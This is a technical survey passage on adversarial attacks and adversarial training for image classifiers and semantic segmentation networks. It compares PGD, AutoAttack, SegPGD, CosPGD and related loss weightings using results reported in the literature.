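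The public leaderboard RobustBench lists an AutoAttack accuracy and a best known accuracy for each of more than 120 defences, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), so PGD accuracies for recent networks have to come from individual papers. Hameed and Buesser (2022), in *Boundary Adversarial Examples Against Adversarial Overfitting*, trained an 18-layer network with PGD-10 five times. On average it had 52.6% accuracy under PGD-20 and 48.0% under AutoAttack, a gap of 4.6 points. The gaps in the results given earlier are similar, at 3.7 points for multi-step PGD in Mehouachi and Jabari's comparison and 4.1 points for the stable TRADES run on CIFAR-100.

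### Why a gap remains

Some of the gap comes from using too few steps. Using 100 steps with restarts accounts for 2.2 of the 3.0 points for the PGD-trained network in the first row of the table, but only a little over one point for each of the other two standard networks.

Adapting the step size hardly strengthens the attack on these networks. APGD does this, and it lowers accuracy by at most 0.3 points more than PGD with a well-chosen fixed step. A poorly chosen fixed step weakens PGD by more than that. On the network in the first row, accuracy under PGD was 44.8% with steps of a quarter of the budget and 46.5% with steps of twice the budget.

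The remaining issue is the loss function. PGD usually maximizes the cross-entropy, which depends only on the probability of the correct class and can be higher for a correctly classified image than for a misclassified one. Suppose that one allowed perturbation of a cat image gives "cat" a probability of 0.40 and "dog", "frog" and "deer" 0.20 each. The image is still classified as "cat", with a loss of 0.92. Another perturbation gives "cat" 0.45 and "dog" 0.46, so the image is misclassified, but the loss is only 0.80. An attack that maximized the cross-entropy perfectly would pick the first perturbation over the second, and the image would count as robust.

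The gradient has a related weakness:

$$\nabla_x \ell = \sum_{i \neq y} p_i \,\nabla_x \big(z_i - z_y\big)$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of class $i$, $p_i$ its probability and $y$ the correct class. Each wrong class influences the step in proportion to its current probability. If "dog" has a probability of 0.30 and "frog" 0.01, the dog gradient gets thirty times the weight of the frog gradient, even if some allowed perturbation would turn the image into a "frog" and none would turn it into a "dog". Targeted APGD avoids this by choosing a wrong class $t$ and maximizing

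$$\frac{z_t - z_y}{z_{(1)} - \tfrac{1}{2}\big(z_{(3)} + z_{(4)}\big)}$$

where $z_{(k)}$ is the $k$-th largest logit. The denominator cancels any rescaling of the logits. AutoAttack repeats the attack for the nine highest-scoring wrong classes, which on CIFAR-10 means all of them.

Whether the attack is targeted matters more here than the shape of the loss. On the early-stopped network, Croce and Hein measured 55.7% accuracy under the untargeted version of this attack with five restarts, and 53.4% under the targeted version. On networks with masked gradients, though, the choice of loss alone can determine whether an attack succeeds. A network by Pang and colleagues (2020), which had no adversarial training, kept 85.7% accuracy under PGD on the cross-entropy but only 0.5% under the same PGD on the margin loss.

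The gap has persisted as networks have improved. Habibi and colleagues report that adversarial training on CIFAR-10 has used up to 300 million different synthetic images. In *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD* (2026), Al-Najjar and Jelasity attacked strong networks trained with images from diffusion models. The table shows one architecture's accuracy, in percent, under 100 steps of APGD at 8/255.

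| Dataset | Cross-entropy, untargeted | Targeted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 70.3 | 67.3 | 3.0 |
| SVHN (photographs of house numbers) | 68.3 | 64.0 | 4.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | 44.1 | 38.8 | 5.3 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 37.4 | 31.3 | 6.2 |

The difference is largest on the two datasets with the most classes, which makes sense if the untargeted attack misses some of the wrong classes. The number of classes cannot fully explain the difference, though, because it also varies between SVHN and CIFAR-10, which both have ten.

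The targeted attack took five to seven times as long as the untargeted one. Al-Najjar and Jelasity also built a faster attack that starts on the cross-entropy and then switches to an untargeted loss based on differences between logits. It reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 67.4%, nearly as low as the targeted attack did, in about the same time as the ordinary untargeted one. An attacker can therefore find most of the errors that PGD misses by using gradients of a different loss, so these errors are mostly not isolated peaks that gradients cannot reach. The conjecture of Mądry and colleagues holds up quite well for how high the cross-entropy can go, but less well for how many images an attacker can get misclassified.

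### Robust overfitting is about the training images

A larger and better-known problem with PGD training is that robust accuracy on test images falls late in training, which has little to do with the choice of attack. Rice and colleagues trained a wide network on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs against ten PGD steps of 2/255 and cut the learning rate tenfold at epochs 100 and 150. Robust test accuracy fell by about eight points from its peak. Accuracy on clean test images rose from 86.1% to 86.6% over the same period, so monitoring clean accuracy alone would not have revealed the decline.

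They found the same decline on other datasets. Robust accuracy fell from 61.0% to 54.4% on SVHN and from 28.1% to 21.4% on CIFAR-100. On ImageNet, with a perturbation budget of 4/255, further training of a released network lowered its robust accuracy from 37.3% at its best to an average of 14.5%. Larger networks were more robust but declined too. Penalizing large weights, masking patches of the images and blending pairs of images all helped less than stopping early. Only more data clearly improved on early stopping. With 500,000 extra images labelled by a standard classifier, the best checkpoint of an 18-layer network reached 59.8%, compared with 53.3% without them.

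This pattern cannot be the result of the network learning to make PGD ineffective, because its accuracy under PGD would then stay steady while its accuracy under AutoAttack fell. Hameed and Buesser measured both accuracies at the best checkpoint and at the end of training. The figures are percentages, averaged over five runs.

| Dataset | Checkpoint | PGD-20 | AutoAttack | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
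| CIFAR-10 | Best | 52.64 | 48.04 | 4.60 |
| CIFAR-10 | Last | 45.06 | 42.64 | 2.42 |
| CIFAR-100 | Best | 29.50 | 25.05 | 4.45 |
| CIFAR-100 | Last | 22.11 | 19.97 | 2.14 |
| SVHN | Best | 53.21 | 45.59 | 7.62 |
| SVHN | Last | 44.70 | 39.97 | 4.73 |

As robust overfitting sets in, accuracy falls under both attacks, but faster under PGD. The gap between the two accuracies therefore shrinks on all three datasets, even as a share of PGD accuracy. By this measure, the final networks overfit less to PGD than networks from earlier in training, although they overfit more to their training images.

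Remedies for robust overfitting can widen the gap between PGD-20 and AutoAttack accuracy. Hameed and Buesser tested one that shifts the network's weights during training to raise the loss on examples where it is already low. On CIFAR-10, it nearly eliminated the late decline in robust accuracy. At the best checkpoint, it raised accuracy by 5.5 points under PGD-20 but only 2.4 under the stronger AutoAttack, so the gap grew to 7.7 points. Combining it with their own method widened the gap to 8.8. The architecture and both attacks were the same throughout, so these differences come from training rather than from a fixed weakness of PGD-20.

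Papers often blur the two problems, partly through the terms they use. Hameed and Buesser call robust overfitting "adversarial overfitting" in their title. *Parameter Interpolation Adversarial Training for Robust Image Classification* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) shows the late decline in several recent training methods and calls it "overfitting".

Robust overfitting can also be mistaken for overfitting to PGD. In Croce and Hein's results, the CIFAR-100 network of Rice and colleagues has 19.0% accuracy under AutoAttack, about nine points below the reported 28.1%. But its accuracy is already down to 20.6% under PGD-100. The reported 28.1% came from the best checkpoint, and 20.6% is close to what Rice and colleagues measured at the end of training. Croce and Hein most likely tested weights from the end of training, in which case most of the nine-point drop is robust overfitting.

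The same confusion can make a new training method look better than it is. In Rice and colleagues' experiments, early-stopped PGD training reached 57.7% accuracy under the 20-step attack used to evaluate TRADES, compared with the 56.6% reported for TRADES. When they trained TRADES to the end, its accuracy also fell, from 55.9% to 49.4%. A method that curbs robust overfitting will therefore beat PGD training run to the end, regardless of how it affects robustness to other attacks.

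### Learning from PGD's examples

PGD's perturbations change as the network trains, so PGD training amounts to ordinary training on a changing dataset. In *On Robust Overfitting*, Tian and Mao (2023) tested whether that dataset becomes harder to learn from. They saved the network's weights at intervals during PGD training. For each saved network, they used PGD to perturb all the training and test images, trained a new network from scratch on the perturbed training images, and tested it on the perturbed test images.

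On CIFAR-10, the new network's test error rose from 3.6% with perturbations from checkpoint 80 to 23.9% with perturbations from checkpoint 120, and robust overfitting began between those checkpoints. On CIFAR-100, the error rose from 19% to 49.0%. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, robust overfitting did not occur and the error stayed low. A stronger penalty on large weights during PGD training reduced both robust overfitting and the new network's error.

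Tian and Mao explain the rise with a quantity they call local dispersion:

$$\gamma(x,y) = \mathbb{E}_{\rho,\rho'}\,\big\| Q(x+\rho,\,y) - Q(x+\rho',\,y) \big\|_2^2$$

$Q$ is the image that PGD returns, and $\rho$ and $\rho'$ are independent random noise within the budget. When dispersion is low, PGD moves two slightly different versions of an image to nearly the same place, so learning one helps with the other. They prove an upper bound on the difference between training and test error that grows with the square root of the average dispersion. In their experiments, dispersion increased during PGD training. The perturbed images moved closer to the clean ones while the directions of the perturbations spread out. They tentatively attribute this to a more intricate class boundary.

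The bound permits a larger error but does not force one, so the evidence that dispersion causes the error to rise is mostly that the two rise together. The starting error is also suspiciously low. Tian and Mao report that ordinary training on clean CIFAR-10 images gives a test error of about 4%, so the perturbed images were, if anything, slightly easier to classify. PGD uses the correct label to compute each perturbation, even for test images, so the new network may have classified images partly by their perturbations. Zhao and colleagues' finding that PGD perturbations within a class resemble one another is consistent with this explanation. If it is right, the error later rose because the perturbations were losing their class pattern. Either way, PGD perturbed both the training and the test images, so the experiment measures generalization to new images, not robustness to other attacks.

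### Larger budgets and other norms

A PGD-trained network can also fail when the attacker uses perturbations that training never allowed. Mądry and colleagues tested their networks with PGD at a range of budgets and found that accuracy at smaller budgets was at least as high as at the training budget. This is reassuring because FGSM-trained networks that have collapsed can fail at small steps while resisting larger ones. Training did not give the same protection beyond its own budget, and on MNIST accuracy dropped sharply soon after it. Some decline is unavoidable, since an attacker who can change every pixel by more than half of its range can turn any image uniformly grey.

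Mądry and colleagues also limited the perturbation's total length (the ℓ2 norm) instead of the change to each value. Some protection should carry over, because the two sets of allowed perturbations overlap. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, a common ℓ2 limit for CIFAR-10 is 0.5. A perturbation of that length spread evenly over all 3,072 values changes each by about 2.3 levels on the 0–255 scale, well within a training limit of eight. Concentrated on a single value, it changes that value by 127 levels, far more than the training limit allows.

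Their MNIST network, trained with a budget of 0.3 per pixel, kept fairly good accuracy against perturbations up to a length of 4.5, which were large enough to confuse a person. However, they tested this only with PGD, which may overestimate that network's accuracy. On their public MNIST network and at its training budget, Croce and Hein measured 90.6% accuracy under targeted APGD but 88.6% under Square Attack. This gap is again a sign of masking, so the true accuracy under a length limit could also be lower than PGD indicated. Reweighting the loss inside the attack would not address failures on perturbations outside the training budget, because every perturbation it produced would still lie within that budget.

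## How does the dynamic weighting of correct and misclassified pixels work?

SegPGD is the segmentation attack whose weighting later work copied. It starts by raising the loss only on pixels that the network still classifies correctly, then gradually increases the weight on misclassified pixels.

Gu, Zhao and colleagues introduced the weighting in *SegPGD* to make the attack stronger with the same number of steps, not to reduce overfitting to PGD. They note that fooling a segmentation network can take more than 100 steps, far too many to run on every training batch. The weighting could still reduce overfitting, because a stronger attack leaves a smaller gap Γ to the worst loss.

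### Why misclassified pixels dominate the attack

A segmentation network often makes more than 100,000 predictions per image, and a single perturbation has to make as many of them wrong as possible. Plain PGD follows the sign of the gradient of the summed cross-entropy losses. Multiplying the whole sum by a positive constant doesn't change any sign, so a pixel's influence on the attack depends on how large its gradient is compared with those of the other pixels.

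Croce, Singh and Hein derived bounds on this size in *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models*. For a pixel with logits $u$, $K$ possible classes and probability $p_y$ on the correct class,

$$\frac{K}{K-1}(1-p_y)^2 \;\le\; \|\nabla_u \ell\|_2^2 \;\le\; (1-p_y)^2 + (1-p_y)$$

The derivation is short. The gradient has the entry $p_y - 1$ for the correct class and $p_k$ for each wrong class $k$, so its squared length is $(1-p_y)^2$ plus the sum of the squared wrong-class probabilities. Those probabilities add up to $1-p_y$. Their squares have the smallest sum when all of them are equal, which gives the lower bound. No square exceeds the probability itself, which gives the upper bound. (The upper bound can be tightened to $2(1-p_y)^2$, because the squares of non-negative numbers never add up to more than the square of their sum.)

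The length of the gradient is therefore roughly proportional to $1-p_y$, so it grows as the network becomes more wrong. In Pascal VOC, a set of photographs with 20 object classes plus background, a pixel with a probability of 0.9 on the correct class has a gradient of length 0.10 to 0.14. At a probability of 0.01, the length is 1.01 to 1.40, seven to fourteen times as much. The effect on the perturbation also depends on how strongly each pixel's logits respond to the input, which the bounds don't include. But when Gu and colleagues recorded the loss during attacks, misclassified pixels accounted for most of it.

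In image classification this growth does no harm, because the attack has already succeeded once the prediction is wrong. In segmentation it wastes steps, because raising the loss on a misclassified pixel adds no new error and can pull the perturbation away from changes that would make other pixels misclassified. *TsallisPGD* (Matyasko, Lou and colleagues, 2026) reports that early tests with plain PGD even led to a mistaken belief that segmentation models are inherently more robust than classifiers.

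### The SegPGD algorithm

SegPGD starts from a random perturbation within the budget and repeats four operations at each step $t$ of $T$:

1. Run the network on the current image and split the pixels into a correct set $C$ and a wrong set $W$.
2. Compute the weighted loss
$$L_t = \frac{1-\lambda(t)}{N}\sum_{i\in C}\ell_i + \frac{\lambda(t)}{N}\sum_{i\in W}\ell_i$$
where $\ell_i$ is the cross-entropy of pixel $i$ and $N$ is the number of pixels.
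3. Move every input value by $\alpha$ along the sign of the gradient of $L_t$.
4. Clip the result back into the budget and the valid range of pixel values.

The attack splits the pixels again at every step, so a pixel's weight changes as soon as its prediction changes. Only the first two operations differ from ordinary PGD, and they add negligible computation because the attack has to compute the predictions anyway.

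Gu and colleagues list three schedules for λ, one linear, one logarithmic and one exponential:

$$\lambda(t)=\frac{t-1}{2T},\qquad \lambda(t)=\tfrac12\log_2\!\Big(1+\frac{t-1}{T}\Big),\qquad \lambda(t)=\tfrac12\Big(2^{(t-1)/T}-1\Big)$$

For a 20-step attack they give these values:

| Step | Linear | Logarithmic | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.125 | 0.161 | 0.095 |
| 11 | 0.250 | 0.292 | 0.207 |
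| 16 | 0.375 | 0.404 | 0.341 |
| 20 | 0.475 | 0.482 | 0.466 |

In all three, λ starts at zero and approaches 1/2 without reaching it. At λ = 1/2 all pixels would have equal weight, as in plain PGD, so the attack moves towards equal weighting but never gives misclassified pixels more weight than correct ones. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025), a benchmark of segmentation and detection models, incorrectly describes the late steps as scaling the loss of misclassified pixels higher than that of correct ones.

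Short attacks end well before correct and misclassified pixels are weighted equally. With three steps, the linear schedule gives λ = 0, 1/6 and 1/3, so even at the last step a misclassified pixel has half the weight of a correct one. With seven steps, a misclassified pixel has three quarters of the weight of a correct one at the last step.

With a single step, λ is zero, and SegPGD becomes a version of FGSM that ignores misclassified pixels, which Gu and colleagues call SegFGSM. Across two architectures and two datasets, SegFGSM lowered mIoU more than FGSM did, by five to six points for normally trained networks and one to three points for adversarially trained ones. For example, a normally trained PSPNet (a common segmentation architecture) had an mIoU on Pascal VOC of 36.8% under FGSM and 30.8% under SegFGSM.

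The multi-step attack, SegPGD, also beat plain PGD. On a PSPNet trained against three-step PGD on Pascal VOC, 100 steps of PGD reduced mIoU to 13.9%, while 100 steps of SegPGD reduced it to 9.7%. The difference was smaller on a PSPNet trained against seven-step PGD, where mIoU was 17.0% under PGD and 16.2% under SegPGD.

### An example with one shared input value

Suppose a single input value affects two output pixels. The network still classifies pixel A correctly but already misclassifies pixel B. Raising the input value by one unit increases the loss of pixel A by 1 and reduces the loss of pixel B by 3. Both attacks run for T = 20 steps, and we assume for now that these gradients never change.

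Plain PGD adds the two gradients, gets 1 − 3 = −2, and lowers the value at every step. This makes B more wrong and moves A further from an error. SegPGD, with the linear schedule, uses

$$(1-\lambda)\cdot 1 + \lambda\cdot(-3) = 1-4\lambda$$

which is positive as long as λ is below 1/4. The attack raises the value for steps 1 to 10, leaves it alone at step 11, where λ is exactly 1/4, and lowers it from step 12 on. With the logarithmic schedule the switch would come earlier, after step 9, and with the exponential one after step 12.

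If the gradients stayed fixed, SegPGD could end up exactly where plain PGD does. With a budget of eight levels and steps of two, the value would climb from zero to +8 in four steps and stay there until step 11. The nine downward steps would then take it to −8.

The early steps help only if they change the gradients. If raising the value makes the network misclassify A, A's gradient might rise from 1 to 4, because cross-entropy gradients grow on misclassified pixels. Both pixels now have weight λ, so the total is λ(4 − 3) and the attack keeps raising the value. If B is still misclassified, the attack has fooled both pixels. Plain PGD would have missed this because its first step lowered the value.

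The outcome is worse if B becomes correctly classified again before A is misclassified. B then joins the correct set with its gradient of −3, so the total turns negative and the next step goes down. That step may cause B to be misclassified again, which would turn the total positive and send the attack back up.

### Why SegPGD does not ignore misclassified pixels

With λ fixed at zero, this back-and-forth could continue for the whole attack, because the loss doesn't penalize a step that makes a fooled pixel correct again. Under SegPGD, the back-and-forth can happen only until λ reaches 1/4. Gu and colleagues say they raise λ for this reason. They report that fooled pixels can become "benign" again after a few steps if the attack ignores them, and that a small fixed weight can have the same effect once most pixels are wrong.

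Gu and colleagues distinguish between pixels that the network misclassifies on the clean image and pixels that the attack has flipped. They argue that the first kind rarely becomes correct under a small perturbation, so a first step with λ = 0 loses little, whereas pixels that the attack has only just flipped can flip back more easily. They present this as part of a convergence analysis, but it is an informal argument about individual steps and does not prove that SegPGD converges to a better perturbation. They support it with plots in which SegPGD makes the network misclassify more pixels than PGD does after the same number of steps.

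Gu and colleagues also compared the linear schedule with equal weights, with λ fixed at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and with λ = 0 throughout. The linear schedule lowered mIoU more than any of these. They chose it over the two other dynamic schedules because it was simpler and all three performed about equally well. They did not try the reverse schedule, from equal weights to correct pixels only, which would have tested whether the order matters.

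Fooled pixels that return to their original class are a problem for other kinds of attack too. *SegPAR* (2026) proposes an attack that changes few pixels and uses only the network's predictions. Its search rewards changed predictions, and the paper points out that a standard reward counts these returns as successes. *SegPAR* instead compares each prediction with the one on the clean image.

### Other ways to weight the pixels

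Attacking only the correctly classified pixels is an older idea than SegPGD. *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2017) proposed Dense Adversary Generation (DAG), which assigns a random wrong class to each pixel. At each step, DAG raises the logit of the assigned class and lowers that of the correct class for the pixels that are still classified correctly. It stops when no such pixels remain or after 200 steps. On one network, DAG reduced mIoU on Pascal VOC from 65.5% to 4.1%. Randomly shuffling the same perturbations left mIoU at 65.5%, so the drop was due to their pattern rather than their size.

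DAG has no fixed budget, so these figures are not comparable with those for SegPGD. *Proximal Splitting Adversarial Attacks for Semantic Segmentation* (2022) reports that DAG rarely fools every pixel on Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes, even after hundreds of steps, and that DAG's released code therefore stops at 99% of pixels. Gu and colleagues treat DAG as SegPGD with λ = 0. When they ran it with PGD steps, SegPGD was stronger for the same number of gradient computations.

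Masked cross-entropy, one of the losses Croce, Singh and Hein propose, follows the same rule but without random target classes. It keeps the cross-entropy of correctly classified pixels and sets that of misclassified pixels to zero. Croce, Singh and Hein acknowledge that misclassified pixels may become correct again and the attack may oscillate.

Their other main proposal replaces cross-entropy with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a bounded measure of how far the predicted probabilities are from the correct label. It needs no mask. Its gradient is the cross-entropy gradient multiplied by

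$$w(p_y) = \tfrac12\, p_y \ln\frac{1+p_y}{p_y}$$

which shrinks to zero as the probability of the correct class does. A confidently misclassified pixel therefore hardly affects the step, while one that is only just wrong still counts.

Agnihotri, Jung and Keuper (2023), in *CosPGD*, also use a smooth weight, multiplying each pixel's loss by the cosine similarity between its predicted probabilities $p$ and the correct label, which equals $p_y/\|p\|_2$. They object that SegPGD treats a barely correct pixel the same as a confidently correct one, and that its weights jump whenever a prediction flips. They also argue that raising λ gradually removes the benefit of the weighting. Because cosine similarity does not require a correct class, their attack also works on tasks such as estimating motion between video frames.

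The table compares the weights for a pixel with two possible classes. Each column is scaled so that a correct pixel with full confidence has a weight of 1. The CosPGD column holds the cosine constant within each step.

| Probability of correct class | Plain PGD | Masked, or SegPGD at step 1 | SegPGD at step 11 of 20 | CosPGD | Jensen-Shannon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
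| 0.60 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| 0.40 | 1 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.55 | 0.72 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.01 | 0.07 |

The smooth weights distinguish between the pixels in the last two rows, which SegPGD cannot do. A pixel at 0.40 could easily recover, so it should keep some weight, but a pixel at 0.01 probably won't. SegPGD at step 11 gives both the same weight, so the pixel at 0.01 still affects the step more because its cross-entropy gradient is larger.

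Agnihotri and colleagues measured how much the gradient changed from one step to the next. Under SegPGD the changes grew during the attack, while under CosPGD they stayed stable and the gradient reversed direction less often. They report that an undefended network had an mIoU of 6.8% under PGD, 2.7% under SegPGD and almost zero under CosPGD. In one of their examples, PGD and SegPGD changed the network's prediction for most of the image to a class that was present in part of it, so the prediction for that part stayed correct. CosPGD changed the prediction for that part as well.

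Attacks can also weight pixels by class. Intersection over union for a class is at most the share of its pixels that the network classifies correctly, because pixels wrongly assigned to the class only increase the denominator. Croce, Singh and Hein therefore built a balanced version of masked cross-entropy that divides each pixel's loss by the number of training pixels in its class. If road pixels are nine times as common as pedestrian pixels, each pedestrian pixel gets nine times the weight of a road pixel. The balanced loss lowers mIoU more effectively than the unbalanced one but can leave more pixels correct overall.

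### Which weighting gives the strongest attack?

Croce, Singh and Hein compared these attacks on six networks at three budgets each, with 300 steps per attack. On pixel accuracy, masked cross-entropy was the best single attack in 11 of the 18 cases and Jensen-Shannon in the other seven. The balanced loss gave the lowest mIoU of any single attack in 15 cases. SegPGD matched the best attack on pixel accuracy in a few cases but never beat it.

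Masking's success is surprising because ignoring misclassified pixels did worse than the schedule in Gu and colleagues' ablation. The difference in optimizers probably explains much of the discrepancy. Croce, Singh and Hein optimized their losses with APGD. They applied the mask only to the gradient, and APGD used the full cross-entropy to choose which point to resume from. The full cross-entropy falls when misclassified pixels become correctly classified again, so APGD is less likely to resume from a point where many have changed back. Gu and colleagues used plain PGD, with a fixed step size of about a third of the perturbation budget and no such safeguard.

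Croce, Singh and Hein gave their own losses another advantage by optimizing them in three stages. They allowed perturbations of up to twice the budget for 90 steps, up to 1.5 times the budget for another 90, and up to the budget itself for the last 120. They ran SegPGD and CosPGD with plain PGD, tuning the step size but not using these stages. The comparison therefore mixes the effect of the weights with that of the optimizer.

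Matyasko and colleagues separated the two by running every loss on APGD with the shrinking limit. The table shows the percentage of pixels classified correctly under attack by one adversarially trained network that both papers tested on Pascal VOC. Lower figures mean a stronger attack. Without an attack, the network classifies 92.7% of pixels correctly. "Original" refers to the comparison by Croce, Singh and Hein.

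| Attack loss | Original, 4/255 | Original, 8/255 | Original, 12/255 | Same optimizer, 4/255 | Same optimizer, 8/255 | Same optimizer, 12/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain cross-entropy | – | – | – | 89.0 | 77.2 | 53.1 |
| SegPGD | 88.7 | 74.2 | 45.3 | 88.7 | 73.0 | 35.9 |
| CosPGD | 89.0 | 77.8 | 56.6 | 88.8 | 73.1 | 34.6 |
| Jensen-Shannon | 88.7 | 73.9 | 38.6 | 88.7 | 74.0 | 38.4 |
| Masked cross-entropy | 89.2 | 74.0 | 31.5 | 89.2 | 73.8 | 31.5 |
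| Balanced masked | 90.4 | 77.4 | 36.9 | – | – | – |
| Tsallis | – | – | – | 88.7 | 72.8 | 30.7 |

The two papers report nearly the same results for Jensen-Shannon and masked cross-entropy, as expected, because both used the same optimizer for them. At the largest budget, SegPGD improved by more than nine points, and its gap to masked cross-entropy shrank from 13.8 points to 4.4. About two thirds of the original gap at that budget therefore had little to do with the weights.

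The results for CosPGD changed even more. In the original comparison, it was weaker than SegPGD on pixel accuracy in all 18 cases, contrary to what its developers had found. With the same optimizer, it is usually stronger. Its implementation may also have contributed to the earlier result. Agnihotri and colleagues turn the logits into probabilities with a softmax, while Croce, Singh and Hein describe a version that applies a sigmoid to each logit separately. For a pixel with logits of 6 for the correct class and 10 for a wrong one, the softmax version gives a weight of about 0.02 and the sigmoid version about 0.7. The sigmoid version would therefore barely suppress such a pixel, although the network strongly favors the wrong class.

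Even with the same optimizer, the case for some weighting is strong. SegPGD reduced pixel accuracy more than plain cross-entropy did in all 21 of Matyasko and colleagues' settings. It reduced accuracy more than masked cross-entropy in six, all on the three most robust networks at budgets of 4/255 and 8/255. Masked cross-entropy was the stronger attack in the other 15, which covered those three networks at 12/255 and the less robust networks at every budget.

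Croce, Singh and Hein suggested an explanation for a similar pattern with Jensen-Shannon. When the budget is large for the network, the attack pushes fooled pixels far past the class boundary, where they are unlikely to recover, so ignoring them is safe. When the budget is small, many fooled pixels stay close to the boundary and still need some weight. This also fits Gu and colleagues' reason for their schedule. They were right that fooled pixels can recover, but how much this matters depends on the network and the budget.

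No weighting is best in every case, so Croce, Singh and Hein combine their attacks in a test suite called SEA, the segmentation counterpart of AutoAttack. SEA runs the masked, balanced and Jensen-Shannon attacks and keeps the most damaging results. At 12/255 it reduced the accuracy of the network in the table to 28.1%, lower than any single attack did. Unlike AutoAttack, SEA includes no attack that works without gradients, so it could overestimate the robustness of a network with masked gradients.

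### Newer schedules

The strongest single attack in the table, from Matyasko and colleagues, again changes its weights over time. It replaces cross-entropy with a generalization called Tsallis cross-entropy, which multiplies each pixel's gradient by $p_y^{1-q}$. When $q = 1$ this is plain cross-entropy, and lower values shift the attack towards pixels that the network classifies correctly with high confidence. In their analysis the gradient peaks near

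$$p_y^\star = \frac{1-q}{2-q}$$

so $q=-2$ concentrates on pixels with a probability of about 0.75 and $q=0$ on those near 0.5.

Matyasko and colleagues first tried fixed values of $q$ and found that the best one varied with the dataset, network, budget and metric. They then tested six linear schedules on validation images and chose the one that raises $q$ from −2 to 1. Like SegPGD, this attack starts with the weight on correct pixels and ends close to plain cross-entropy, but without a hard split between correct and misclassified pixels. Its average rank on pixel accuracy was 1.4 among six attacks, compared with 2.4 for masked cross-entropy, 2.8 for CosPGD, 3.7 for Jensen-Shannon, 4.1 for SegPGD and 6.0 for plain cross-entropy.

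Song, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Erosion Attack for Adversarial Training to Enhance Semantic Segmentation Robustness*, propose nearly the opposite order. Their attack, EroSeg, starts with correct pixels on which the network's confidence is low, because these are the easiest to flip, and then spreads to more confident ones. The limit on confidence at step $t$ is

$$\tau_t = 1-(1-\tau_0)\,e^{-\beta t}$$

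with $\tau_0 = 0.8$ and $\beta = 0.8$. Song and colleagues argue that segmentation networks use neighbouring pixels to correct individual predictions, so errors at weak points help to topple the more stable pixels around them. They report that EroSeg was stronger than PGD, SegPGD and CosPGD at every attack length from three to 50 steps, and that it brought mIoU below 3% within ten.

The order in which EroSeg attacks pixels may contribute little to that result. The limit rises to 0.91 at step 1 and 0.98 at step 3, so after a few steps EroSeg attacks almost all the correct pixels, much as masked cross-entropy does. EroSeg also gives object pixels more than twice the weight of background pixels, which should lower mIoU whatever the order, since background is only one of the 21 classes in Pascal VOC. In Song and colleagues' own tests, attacking only object pixels did more damage than attacking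 all pixels. A comparison with masked cross-entropy under the same class weights would show how much the gradual spread adds.

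## Does training with the weighted attack make segmentation models more robust?

Training with SegPGD makes segmentation networks more robust than training with plain PGD, as long as the attack alters every training image. Gu and colleagues altered only half the images in each batch, and later tests found almost no robustness in networks trained that way, whether or not the attack used weights.

### The 2022 experiments

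Gu and colleagues trained two architectures, PSPNet and DeepLabv3, on Pascal VOC (10,582 training images) and Cityscapes (2,975). Both used a 50-layer network as their backbone, the part that extracts features from the image before the remaining layers label the pixels. For each batch, they attacked half the images with a budget of 8/255, left the other half clean, and added the two losses. They trained each network twice and averaged the results.

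The table gives the mIoU of PSPNet, in percent, on clean images and under PGD tests of increasing length.

| Dataset | Training attack | Clean | PGD-10 | PGD-20 | PGD-40 | PGD-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC | PGD, 3 steps | 74.51 | 20.04 | 17.34 | 15.84 | 13.89 |
| VOC | SegPGD, 3 steps | 75.38 | 26.60 | 20.69 | 17.19 | 14.49 |
| VOC | PGD, 7 steps | 74.99 | 21.79 | 19.39 | 17.99 | 16.97 |
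| VOC | SegPGD, 7 steps | 74.45 | 25.73 | 22.05 | 20.61 | 19.23 |
| Cityscapes | PGD, 3 steps | 71.28 | 28.79 | 17.30 | 9.29 | 3.95 |
| Cityscapes | SegPGD, 3 steps | 71.01 | 33.52 | 25.23 | 19.22 | 13.04 |
| Cityscapes | PGD, 7 steps | 69.85 | 26.00 | 24.75 | 23.86 | 22.80 |
| Cityscapes | SegPGD, 7 steps | 70.21 | 27.13 | 25.56 | 24.29 | 23.13 |

SegPGD training gives better results in every comparison under PGD attack here, but the size of the gain varies a lot. On VOC with three training steps, its lead shrinks from 6.6 points under PGD-10 to 0.6 under PGD-100, so testing with only ten steps would have overestimated the gain about tenfold.

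The Cityscapes results suggest that the weights mainly substitute for extra attack steps. Three-step PGD is evidently too short there, since the network trained with it falls from 28.79% under PGD-10 to 3.95% under PGD-100. The weights recover nine points of that loss. Seven-step PGD fixes most of the problem by itself, and the weights then add only 0.3 points. On VOC, the gain under PGD-100 instead grows from 0.6 points with three steps to 2.3 with seven. If weighting only made up for a short attack, its benefit should have shrunk on VOC too.

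Extra attack steps also improve robustness more than weights do. Training with seven-step PGD beats training with three-step SegPGD under PGD-100, by 2.5 points on VOC and 9.8 on Cityscapes. However, going from three steps to seven roughly doubles the computation needed for training, while the weights add almost none.

Gu and colleagues write that SegPGD training gave better results under all the attacks they tried, but their figures contain exceptions. On VOC, PGD-trained PSPNets scored one to two points higher than SegPGD-trained ones under an iterative attack that limits the total length of the perturbation. Some of the other tests were too weak to rank the networks properly. Under the attack of Carlini and Wagner (CW), for instance, the PGD-trained PSPNet on VOC scored 52.2% when trained with three attack steps and 42.3% when trained with seven, although the seven-step network was better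 under PGD-100.

An even clearer case is DDC-AT, a 2021 method by Xu, Zhao and Jia that adds branches to the network and dynamically assigns pixels to them during adversarial training. The PSPNet trained with it on VOC had the highest mIoU of any network under DeepFool (67.8%) but the lowest of the adversarially trained networks under PGD-100 (10.5%).

### Ten attacks instead of one

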